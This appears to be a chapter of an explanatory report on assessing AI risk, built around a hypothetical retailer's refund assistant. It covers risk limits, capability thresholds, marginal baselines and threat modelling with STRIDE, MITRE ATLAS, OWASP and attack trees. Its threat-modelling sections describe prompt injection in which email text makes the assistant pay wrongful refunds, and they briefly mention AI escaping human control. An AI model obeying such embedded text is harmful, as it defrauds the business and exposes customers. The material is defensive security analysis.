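An organisation can set a limit by estimating how much it could lose without endangering its stability or long-term goals. IEC 31010, the standard on assessment techniques, calls this risk-bearing capacity. If the retailer could not pay its suppliers after losing $100,000 in a month, its capacity is below 500 wrongful refunds of $200, or one for every 80 emails. This is a useful outer limit, but a company would be foolish to accept many of the losses it could survive. Capacity also doesn't account for customers, who may be much less able to bear a loss than the company is.

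Safety regulators often use a different test, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, explains it in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The operator must make the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble" needed to avert a risk, unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten.

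This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a check on product-safety advice would cost the retailer $2,000 a month and prevent harm to customers worth $500 a month. The retailer would reject the check under ordinary analysis, but would have to adopt it with a factor of ten, since the cost is only four times the benefit. Favouring safety in this way makes sense when one party saves the money and another suffers the injury, but much less sense for the retailer's own losses, where it would be spending $2,000 to save itself $500.

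ALARP has two weaknesses. It sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity could pass if every improvement were expensive enough. It also relies heavily on established good practice, which ONR expects operators to take as their starting point. A nuclear operator can consult decades of standards, but a company that connects a language model to a payment service has far less guidance and must argue more of the case itself.

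A numerical ceiling provides the missing upper limit by setting a likelihood and a severity that the organisation will not exceed. Regulators in several industries combine such ceilings with ALARP. Writing about AI often cites the ceilings from aviation and nuclear power, but frequently changes their meaning.

### What the aviation and nuclear figures mean

The aviation figure is one in a billion per flight-hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies it separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

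The number came from rough arithmetic in the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one in 10 million flight-hours for all such causes. Checking the total would have meant analysing every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, which is one in a billion flight-hours.

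*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats the figure as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and converts it to one event in 114,155 plane-years. But the FAA warns that its values are not accident-rate goals. The figure was originally based on an assumption of a hundred failure conditions, so the allowance for all of them together is a hundred times larger, or about one event in 1,140 years of continuous flight. Besides the calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and it will not accept a low calculated probability if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

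The UK nuclear figures are one in 10,000 and one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, quote them as risks of death "per plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues repeat the phrase. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), they are the yearly risk of death from accidents that release radiation, for a hypothetical person most at risk from all the facilities on a site combined. Applying one in 10,000 to each plant would be too lenient, because a single facility that just meets ONR's separate targets for facilities gives a risk of about one in 100,000, ten times lower than the site's limit.

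ONR considers a risk above one in 10,000 unacceptable unless there are exceptional circumstances. A risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million is tolerable, meaning that people will live with it for the sake of the benefits as long as the operator controls it and keeps trying to reduce it. Inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements when the risk is below one in a million, but the law still requires the operator to do what is reasonably practicable. These two figures are guidance for inspectors, not legal limits. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, as HSE (1988) then did.

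The risk to each person is also different from the total risk to everyone exposed. If a retailer with 200,000 customers exposed each of them to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death, it should expect one death every five years. ONR has a separate target for accidents that kill a hundred people or more, with an upper limit of one in 100,000 a year and an objective of one in 10 million a year.

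Neither regulator intends these numbers for attackers. The FAA restricts its figures to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for security decisions because an intelligent adversary plans. A fraudster who finds wording that works on the refund assistant can reuse it the same afternoon, so last month's fraud rate is a poor guide to this month's. The retailer can still set a ceiling on fraud losses and track losses against it, but it should put less trust in a forecast that they will stay below it.

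ONR's advice, which applies to any ceiling, is that refining a calculation until the result falls just below the target does not make the system safer.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models mostly use capability thresholds in place of direct limits on risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. The advantage is that developers can test what a model can do, while nobody has reliable statistics on how often such help would lead to an attack.

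Ziosi and colleagues object that risk depends not only on a model's ability but also on who wants to cause harm and what other obstacles they face. They add that capability thresholds work poorly for some harms, such as unfair treatment of one group of people, which a test of a model's skill will not reveal.

Koessler and colleagues compare limits on risk with capability thresholds. A limit on risk is stated directly in terms of what society cares about, makes it harder to decide afterwards that a result was acceptable, and leaves developers free to find better safeguards. But it depends on estimates that are still very unreliable, and it gives people an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. This is better than choosing a capability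 threshold with no stated reason, but if the risk estimate is wrong, the threshold derived from it will be wrong too. They partly allow for this by saying that the limit should inform the threshold without determining it.

Campos and colleagues describe how to make the link by pairing an indicator of risk with an indicator of how well the controls work. The limit and the value of one indicator then determine the value the other must have. For the refund assistant, suppose the retailer accepts at most $5,000 a month in wrongful refunds, or 25 refunds of $200, and receives 500 fraudulent emails a month. If a fifth of the emails cause the model to order a refund, a check on delivery records must stop at least 75 of the 100 orders. If only a tenth lead to an order with a new version of the model, the check must stop at least 25 of the 50 orders.

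The example also illustrates Ziosi and colleagues' objection. If the number of fraudulent emails doubles, the losses double, although the model and the check work as well as before. A supplier's capability thresholds help the retailer even less, because they concern catastrophic harm, and a model far below them can still pay a fraudster $200.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with some baseline. It is often easier to estimate than total risk, and it tells decision-makers what difference the system would make. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that an organisation should compare an AI system with the process it replaces before deploying it. They also note that organisations commonly don't know how often the old process was right, especially if everyone has long assumed it was safe. Human clerks also pay wrongful refunds,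 and if the retailer never counted those refunds, it cannot tell whether the assistant is worse.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) assesses risks from frontier models by first estimating how each scenario would unfold without language models, using historical rates and case studies, and then estimating what the models add. This method works for cyberattacks, which criminals could attempt without AI, but less well for scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because those have no baseline without AI.

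The choice of baseline can decide the result of a risk assessment. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model. It reports that, as of October 2025, at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to comparison with competitors in their safety frameworks. A developer might, for example, relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that strict safeguards on one more model do little to reduce the total risk if the dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. OpenAI also committed to announcing any relaxation and to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

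The reasoning is sound if its premises hold, but Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer could check them. The developer would have to know that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not matter. Developers struggle to assess capability even in their own models. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to the harm from the first. And people can combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

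A more general objection is that a moving baseline lets the total rise while every step looks small. Suppose the retailer approves each new version of the assistant if its losses are at most 10% higher than the previous version's. Starting from $8,000 a month, eight approvals could take the losses past $17,000 a month, although no one would have approved a doubling. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same danger across the industry, where each model may appear safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

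The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't recall copies the way it can withdraw a model it hosts. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging each open release only by comparison with earlier ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nevertheless applies lighter measures to releases that are well below the best closed models. That saves effort on harmless models, but as the best closed models improve, a model of the same absolute ability qualifies for lighter measures even if it could do as much damage as before.

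A fixed baseline, such as the year before the AI system was introduced, removes much of this drift, but some remains because many organisations can each add a small amount of risk to a total that none of them controls. Marginal risk is therefore good for comparing options but a poor substitute for a limit on total risk.

### The refund assistant's scope and criteria

The retailer could write its scope statement like this:

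> This assessment covers the path from a customer's email to a reply or a refund: the mailbox, the supplier's model, our instructions to it, the order database, the payment service and the staff who take over difficult cases. We can change everything except the model and the payment service. The supplier must tell us before it changes the model. The intended uses are answering customers, looking up orders and paying refunds of up to $200. We also consider false claims, repeated claims, emails that imitate our instructions, requests for other people's data, and questions about product safety. We count losses to the company, to customers and to anyone else in the database. We exclude the supplier's training data, which we cannot examine, and staff use of other chatbots, which the head of IT will assess separately. We will review this statement if the model, the refund limit or the connected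 tools change.

The two criteria need different rules:

| | Money lost | Customers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | Effect on the retailer's objectives (ISO 31000) | Probability and severity of harm (Guide 51), extended to lost privacy and unfair refusals |
| What counts | Refunds that the assistant should not have paid, before any recovery | Serious: an injury after unsafe advice, or a stranger learning someone's address. Lesser: a valid claim refused and not put right within a week |
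| Limit | $5,000 in any calendar month | Serious: less than one person expected in ten years. Lesser: fewer than 20 people a month |
| Within the limit | Add a control if it saves more than it costs | Add a control unless its cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Beyond the limit | Staff approve every refund until the owner has fixed the cause | The owner switches off the function concerned |

The retailer could set the $5,000 limit by comparing the assistant with the clerks. If an audit found that the clerks wrongly paid out $3,000 a month in the year before the assistant arrived, and the assistant saves much more than $2,000 a month in wages, the retailer may reasonably accept the extra $2,000 in losses. It should keep that year as the baseline for later versions. The limits on harm to customers are harder to justify because they are value judgements, and the retailer would do well to ask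 some customers before setting them.

The limit on serious harm is also too strict to verify by testing. One case in ten years is one in 4.8 million emails. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the retailer would need about 14.4 million representative emails with no cases, which is thirty years of its mail. The retailer therefore has to rely mainly on design, for example by giving the assistant no access to other customers' addresses and sending every question about product safety to a person. The limit is still useful because it rules out any design in which safety depends on the model behaving well every time.

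### Threat models that start without them

Ziosi and colleagues point out that scope and objectives depend on findings from later steps, so no one can fix them completely in advance. A dated first version is enough, as long as the retailer records who changed it and why.

If the engineers start without a defined scope, they will probably diagram only the parts they maintain. They may leave out the supplier's model, which receives the email and returns the reply, even though it is the component an attacker is trying to influence. They may also treat unsafe advice about heaters as someone else's responsibility because no one has broken into anything.

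Without limits, the retailer can't tell when it has done enough. A list of 80 threats gives the risk owner no reason to fix the ninth and leave the tenth. If the limit is $5,000 a month, the crude estimate of $8,000 a month in wrongful refunds exceeds it by $3,000, and someone has to act. Without a limit, the retailer accepts the loss by default. Campos and colleagues similarly argue that AI developers that state no limit still set one through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see what it is.

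## Finding the ways an AI system can be attacked

After settling the scope and limits, the retailer's engineers ask what could go wrong if someone attacks the refund assistant. They diagram how data moves through the system, mark where it passes between parties with different levels of trust, and check each part against the usual list of attack types. That list predates language models, so they add attacks from catalogues written for AI. They then work out at least one attack in detail.

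### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram has four basic kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the software, processes act on data, data stores hold it, and data flows move it. Engineers add trust boundaries, which separate elements with different levels of privilege.

In a simple diagram of the refund assistant, the external entities are the customer, the payment service and the staff who take over difficult cases. The two processes are the supplier's model and the retailer's own program, which sends text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. The data stores are the mailbox, the order database and the retailer's written instructions. Nine data flows connect these elements, and seven of them cross a trust boundary:

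| Data flow | From | To | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Customer | Mailbox | From the internet to the retailer |
| Email, instructions and order details | Retailer's program | Supplier's model | From the retailer to the supplier |
| Reply, or request for an action | Supplier's model | Retailer's program | From the supplier to the retailer |
| Order details | Order database | Retailer's program | From records on every customer to a program handling one stranger's email |
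| Refund order | Retailer's program | Payment service | From the retailer to the payment company |
| Reply | Retailer's program | Customer | From the retailer to the internet |
| Difficult case | Retailer's program | Staff | From software to people with wider powers |

The other two flows bring emails and instructions from storage to the retailer's program.

Well-designed conventional software keeps commands apart from data, so it does not run text that a customer enters as a command. But the supplier's model receives the customer's email and the retailer's instructions as one text, so engineers cannot draw a reliable trust boundary inside the model. They can instead draw the boundary around the model and treat its output as if the email's sender might have written it. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) recommend tagging "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram, because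 AI systems behave less predictably than conventional software.

The diagram can also hide problems. In a 2020 position paper, van den Berghe, Joosen and their colleagues at KU Leuven argue that data flow diagrams poorly represent security concepts, the data itself, levels of abstraction, and how the system is deployed. All four matter here. An arrow labelled "text" between the program and the model would not show that a stranger's words and the retailer's instructions travel together, and an arrow to the payment service would not show the $200 limit. The engineers can avoid some of these problems by labelling each arrow with what it carries and who could have written it.

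### STRIDE, element by element

The STRIDE checklist lists six types of attack. Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else. Tampering means changing data or code without permission. Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. Information disclosure means revealing data to people who should not see it, and denial of service means making a system unavailable. Elevation of privilege means gaining powers the attacker should not have.

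In the common version, STRIDE-per-element, analysts check only the categories that make sense for each kind of element. For the refund assistant, this gives 54 questions:

| Kind of element | Number in the diagram | Categories to check | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | 3 | Spoofing, repudiation | 6 |
| Process | 2 | All six | 12 |
| Data store | 3 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 9 |
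| Data flow | 9 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 27 |

Many of the answers will be dull. An encrypted connection, for instance, already deals with most tampering between the retailer and the payment company. But the table makes the team check parts of the system it might otherwise skip. For example, a stranger could pose as someone else to get their address (spoofing), a customer could deny having received a parcel (repudiation), or an employee or intruder could rewrite the refund rules in the stored instructions (tampering).

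Elevation of privilege, one of the threat categories in STRIDE, should lead engineers to the most obvious AI attack, in which a stranger who isn't allowed to issue refunds emails an AI assistant and gets it to issue one. But they will only think of this attack if they already know that a model can follow instructions in an email, because STRIDE lists general types of threat and doesn't explain how AI systems work.

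The method also has analysts examine one element at a time, but an attack on the assistant runs from the mailbox through the program and the model to the payment service. In another version, STRIDE-per-interaction, analysts examine each data flow together with the elements at both ends. This gives more context but requires a larger table, and it still doesn't trace an attack along its whole path.

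### What the AI catalogues add

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Dividing an attack into stages helps the engineers think about what happens before the theft. An attacker might send a few harmless emails to learn how the assistant answers, which the retailer could notice if it were looking. ATLAS doesn't provide steps for assessing a particular system, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out, so the engineers still need a diagram to decide which techniques apply.

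OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications that use language models. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this list to evaluate threat-modelling methods. The researchers searched the literature for methods that cover AI, chose three and applied them to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The methods were the AI-as-a-Service framework, which builds on STRIDE; ADMIn, which starts from attacks on data, models and inputs; and ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that draws on ATLAS and other catalogues.

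| OWASP category | Example in the refund assistant | Methods that found it in the market-report system |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model treats text in an email as an instruction | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address | All three |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker compromises the supplier's model | None |
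| Data and model poisoning | Someone plants harmful examples in training data | All three |
| Improper output handling | The program carries out the model's requests unchecked | None |
| Excessive agency | The assistant can pay refunds without approval | None |
| System prompt leakage | A reply reveals the retailer's refund rules | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Relevant only if the assistant searches a document store of a certain type | Not applicable |
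| Misinformation | Staff rely on a false statement by the assistant | None |
| Unbounded consumption | A flood of long emails runs up the supplier's bill | All three |

All three methods missed five of the nine categories that applied. This gap is serious for the retailer, because improper output handling and excessive agency can turn a misread email into a lost $200. The result comes from one system, which doesn't pay out money, and the researchers left a category blank unless a threat clearly matched it. They also examined only the AI components and the data flows around them. Still, a team that chose any of these methods because it was "for AI" could finish the procedure without asking why the assistant is allowed to pay refunds on its own.

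Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with a software tool. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", so a team can learn something even from an incomplete catalogue. But the developers had not used the methods, so their ratings are weak evidence of how much work each method takes.

OWASP has a separate list for applications that use AI agents. It suits the refund assistant well because its entries include attacks that redirect an agent's goal or misuse its tools. But the list has only ten entries, so it leaves out other attacks, and neither OWASP list helps much with a customer who lies about a parcel.

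NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This makes it easier to describe an attacker precisely. The person who emails the assistant can write to it and read its replies, but cannot see or change the model. Someone who tampers with the model at the supplier needs far more access. Both might want the same refund, but the retailer can do much more to stop the person who sends emails. The draft's stated purpose is to establish a common language for later standards and guides. It does not provide a procedure for finding threats in a particular system, and its terms could still change.

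Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared the catalogues in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They judged that ATLAS did not cover systems with several agents or tools, that OWASP and NIST covered them in part, and that ATLAS and OWASP left out harmful content. Cisco sells security products, and its own framework was the only one to get full marks on all seven points, so the comparison is best treated as a vendor's view. It also predates NIST's new draft. Even so, no single catalogue covers everything the retailer needs.

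### The 2026 STRIDE-AI method

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz try to combine the checklist with the catalogues by giving each STRIDE category a meaning for AI. Spoofing means impersonating a trusted model, and tampering means poisoning data or models. Repudiation means losing the records that trace an output to its source. Information disclosure means model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model to recover its training data. Denial of service means exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege means bypassing a model's safety training or instructions.

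This is a useful prompt for engineers who know STRIDE but not AI. Used alone, it would miss some of the retailer's main threats. It would not cover a stranger who poses as a customer, because the stranger is not impersonating a model, or an assistant that reads out an address from the order database, because the address is not training data. A customer who denies receiving a parcel also falls outside the new meaning of repudiation. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to language-model systems, is less restrictive. It interprets the six categories for language models and links each threat to an OWASP category where one exists. The retailer could likewise ask both the original question and the AI version for each element.

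Mauri and Damiani published a different method, also called STRIDE-AI, in 2021. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, users of this method start with the assets at each stage of machine learning, such as data collection and training, and consider how each asset could fail.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on one chatbot, which ran on the small open model Llama-3-8b and read customers' emails for a fictional company. Using the method, they identified instructions hidden in emails as a likely threat. They then tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, before and after they cleaned the incoming text and marked it off from the chatbot's instructions. The attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

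This is weak evidence that the method finds threats, since researchers already knew about such hidden instructions and nobody tried to find the threats without it. The rates also seem to be rounded, since one category had ten prompts, or 30 trials, and a reported success rate of 85%, which would be 25.5 successes. The 15% rate is not an estimate of wrongful refunds, because the researchers counted any reply that left the chatbot's permitted scope, revealed its instructions or contained prohibited content, and because a real attacker would change tactics after the first failures.

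### An attack tree for one threat

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it down into the steps or choices that lead there. At some points the attacker needs every branch, and at others any one will do. For a refund that the assistant pays because of text in an email, the tree could look like this:

- **Goal: text in an email makes the assistant pay a refund it should not.** The attacker needs all four of these:
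  - **The text reaches the model.** Any one route is enough:
    - the body of an email
    - an attachment
    - several messages that the model reads together
    - a field in the order record that customers can fill in
  - **The model treats the text as an instruction** and requests a refund.
  - **The retailer's program passes on the request.** Either is enough:
    - the program makes no check
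    - the attacker supplies details that satisfy the check, such as a real order number
  - **The money reaches the attacker.** Either is enough:
    - the refund goes back to a card that the attacker used for an order
    - the assistant can send it to a new account

The tree shows where a defence would help most. To stop the text from reaching the model, the retailer would have to close every route, including the order record, which the engineers may have overlooked. A reliable check in the retailer's program would stop the attack whichever route the text took.

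It also prompts the question of whether the assistant can send money to a new account, which neither STRIDE nor the catalogues would have done so directly. If refunds can only go back to the original card, a stranger without an order gains nothing from this attack, and the retailer can probably identify anyone who does gain. The engineers should find out where refunds can go before anyone estimates how often the attack might happen.

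An attack tree takes time to draw and covers only one attacker goal. It includes only the attacks that the people drawing it think of, and the finished tree doesn't show which ones they missed.

### The six threats

The engineers combine related findings and give the risk team six numbered threats:

| | Threat | Aids that led to it | What the attacker needs | What the engineers don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
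| T1 | Text in an email makes the assistant pay a refund it should not | STRIDE (elevation of privilege), OWASP (prompt injection, excessive agency) | An email address and perhaps a real order | How often the model obeys such text, and whether money can go to a new account |
| T2 | A customer gets refunds by making false or repeated claims | STRIDE (repudiation) | A real order and a plausible story | Whether anyone would notice claims from several addresses |
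| T3 | A stranger poses as a customer to get that person's address or order history | STRIDE (spoofing, information disclosure) | The customer's name, email address or order number | What the assistant accepts as proof of identity |
| T4 | Someone changes the assistant's behaviour by tampering with the supplier's model or the retailer's instructions | STRIDE (tampering), OWASP (supply chain) | Access to the supplier's or retailer's systems | How the supplier protects the model, and whether the retailer would notice a change |
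| T5 | A flood of long emails stops the assistant or runs up the supplier's bill | STRIDE (denial of service), OWASP (unbounded consumption) | A way to send bulk email | Whether the contract caps the bill |
| T6 | Text in an email distorts the assistant's summary, so that staff approve a large refund or reveal data | The data flow to staff, OWASP (misinformation) | A case difficult enough for the assistant to pass on | Whether staff read the original email |

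T1 and T2 can end in the same wrongful refund, but in T1 the attacker gives the model an instruction, while in T2 the customer tells a lie that might also fool a clerk. A filter that detects instructions would therefore not stop T2. The $200 limit reduces the loss from each T1 or T2 refund, but it does not help with T3, and staff can exceed it in T6.

Poisoned training data could have the same effect as T4, but the scope statement excludes the supplier's training data, so the engineers note the omission and do not analyse the threat. They leave unsafe advice about heaters to hazard analysis, because it can occur without an attacker.

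### How many threats people find

Researchers have tested how well people carry out this kind of search, mostly on conventional software. In an early study of STRIDE, Scandariato and colleagues measured students' productivity (the number of correct threats they found per hour), precision (the share of their reported threats that were correct) and recall (the share of the threats present that they found).

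Later papers describe that study's results differently. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues write that it found STRIDE fairly slow and prone to missed threats. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, agree that productivity was low but describe precision and recall as relatively high. They are unlikely to both be right about recall, which matters most to someone who wants a complete list of threats, so neither summary is a safe basis for estimating how many a team will miss.

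A later experiment compared STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction and found a significant difference in recall but none in precision or productivity. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison of precision and productivity with 45 master's students, about a fifth of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The students analysed a home monitoring system. Again there was no significant difference, but the data were not precise enough to show that the two versions were equivalent. The students who used STRIDE-per-interaction did slightly better, which does not support the common advice to leave this version to experts.

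In both groups, students reported fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four types. The system may have had fewer of them, but inexperience may also be part of the reason, since Tuma and Mbaka note that experts' findings tend to be spread more evenly across the categories. This should worry the retailer, because T1 is an elevation of privilege and T2 is a form of repudiation.

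In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed two teams of automotive industry experts analysing a mobile app that updates vehicle software. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis. One team, with three members, used STRIDE-per-element and set priorities at the end. The other, with four members including a trainee, used a variant called eSTRIDE, which starts with the most valuable assets and concentrates on threats to them.

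The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The researchers found 15 of the STRIDE team's entries too vague to judge, but considered the other 12 correct, along with all 13 of the eSTRIDE team's. One of the vague entries read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." In one place where the STRIDE team missed a threat, it had written "Repudiation is not a problem." The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found.

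The most useful figure for a manager is that the teams had only six correct threats in common. Together they found 19, so each team alone found about two-thirds of the combined total. There may also have been threats that both missed. Biologists estimate the size of a fish population from how many fish turn up in two separate catches, and the same formula gives a rough answer here:

estimated total = 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26

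By this estimate, each team found about half of the threats, and seven were found by neither. The formula assumes that the teams searched independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. The true total is probably higher if some threats were obvious and others obscure, but it could be lower if the two methods led the teams to examine different parts of the system. With only one team per method, the study also can't show whether the difference in results came from eSTRIDE or from the people who used it. It does show that experienced people can carefully analyse the same system and produce quite different lists of threats.

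### Judging threats with diagrams and AI advice

Once a team has a list, someone has to decide which threats are real. Mbaka and Tuma studied whether a data flow diagram or advice from a language model helps with this, and first published the study as a plan with a pilot. In the pilot, which Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, describe, 41 master's students judged threats to two common software tasks. Each student saw ten real threats and ten bogus ones. Some could ask ChatGPT, running the GPT-3.5 Turbo model. The last column here follows from the two before it:

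| Extra material | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language-model advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with advice accepted more real threats, but also more bogus ones. Those with both the advice and a diagram did little better than chance, which would give ten right answers on average. Everyone with access to the model took its first answer. The groups were small and the model was already old, so the exact numbers matter less than this habit. If a team used AI to check its list, its manager should ask whether anyone challenged the answers.

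The results of the full experiment appear in Mbaka (2025), *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a set of conference slides where the study is titled "Less is more". Extra material was no better than none, and providing both diagrams and language-model advice was no better than providing one. The two kinds of material were equivalent. The plan was to recruit practitioners, but the slides do not include who took part, how many there were or how they scored. The slides therefore support the general conclusion but not an estimate of the effect.

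In a separate experiment, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues gave 98 students in two countries a mixture of real and fabricated threats (*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, 2025). Data flow diagrams had no significant effect on how well students told the real threats from the fabricated ones. Students who also had sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between components, still thought the data flow diagrams were more useful.

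These experiments tested whether people can judge a list of threats that someone else has written, not whether a diagram helps them find threats. The retailer still has reason to keep its diagram, because the flow from the assistant to the staff led to T6, which is easy to overlook without a drawing. But a neat diagram is poor evidence that the team judged its threats correctly.

### Tools that draft the threat model

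Several research groups have tested whether language models can write lists of threats. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) used six tools to generate 56 threat models for two systems with biometric login, then compared these with the work of human novices and experts. The tools' threats bore some resemblance to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and were weakest at finding the threats that experts had found. Prompting mattered about as much as a model's reasoning ability.

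Zelenskiy and Sadovykh (2025), in *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, tested three language models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models quickly produced plausible threats, including some missing from the reference lists, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. If a reference list is incomplete, scoring a model against it can penalise the model for finding a threat that the experts missed.

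Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided that problem by using two applications deliberately built with security flaws. They gave diagrams and descriptions of these to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE. An expert then checked which of the 70 known flaws were covered by the threats each tool identified. ThreMoLIA covered 65 and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in the AI customer support of one application, a bank, while Microsoft's tool covered none of them.

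The result for the AI flaws is the most relevant to the retailer because it suggests that a conventional STRIDE tool can produce a respectable report on the refund assistant and still miss T1. The overall score of 65 needs more caution because it combines two runs for the bank. The researchers also did not count threats that matched no known flaw, so a tool could score well by producing a very long list. They tested a tool they had built, on public applications that may have been in GPT-5's training data, although they changed the names to limit any effect of this.

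In separate runs, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws when given only a diagram, 54 with more documentation, and 52 with more still. Together, the last two runs covered 58. As with the automotive teams, a second search found things that the first had missed.

These tests do not settle how good AI tools are now, because they used models older than the best available in December 2026, and newer ones may well find more. The tests also used different measures, so the poor results from Mollaeefar and colleagues and the good ones from Adamov and colleagues need not conflict. A tool can find many real flaws and still produce a list unlike an expert's. The retailer could sensibly have its engineers make their own list before they see the tool's, and then require evidence for anything they add from it.

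### What a manager can conclude from the list

A manager can more safely read T1 to T6 as the threats one team found on a particular date, with particular aids, than as a complete list for the refund assistant. If the engineers did about as well as one of the automotive teams, a second team would add about three more. Three is a better starting assumption than zero, though only a rough one because the systems differ.

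The manager can test whether the list of threats is complete by asking another team to search the same scope without seeing it. If the second team finds mostly the same threats, the manager has some reason for confidence, although two teams with the same training can miss the same things. If the lists barely overlap, there are probably many threats that neither team has found. For a small system, a fraud investigator and a customer service clerk working without a prepared list might be more useful than a second security team, because they know how people cheat.

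The length of a threat list is a poor measure of its quality, as the comparison of 27 entries with 13 showed. Each threat should have a path through the diagram and a description of what the attacker needs. Without these, nobody can judge the threat or decide what to do about it. The manager should also ask about the questions that produced no threat, because a blank in the record can mean either that the team checked and found no threat, for a reason it could give, or that it didn't get to the question.

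An incomplete list can also make losses appear to be within the retailer's limits when they are not. Suppose the risk team estimates the combined losses from T1 and T2 at $4,900 a month. That is below the $5,000 limit, but it leaves out losses from any important way of getting a wrongful refund that the engineers missed. The manager should leave room for those losses, or ask for a control that caps the total paid out, whatever method the attacker uses.

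## Finding harms that need no attacker

All six threats on the engineers' list involve someone who lies, cheats or interferes. A search for attackers would miss harms that can occur even when everyone is honest. For example, the assistant might refuse a valid claim, tell someone that a damaged heater is safe to use, or reveal the price of a present to its recipient.

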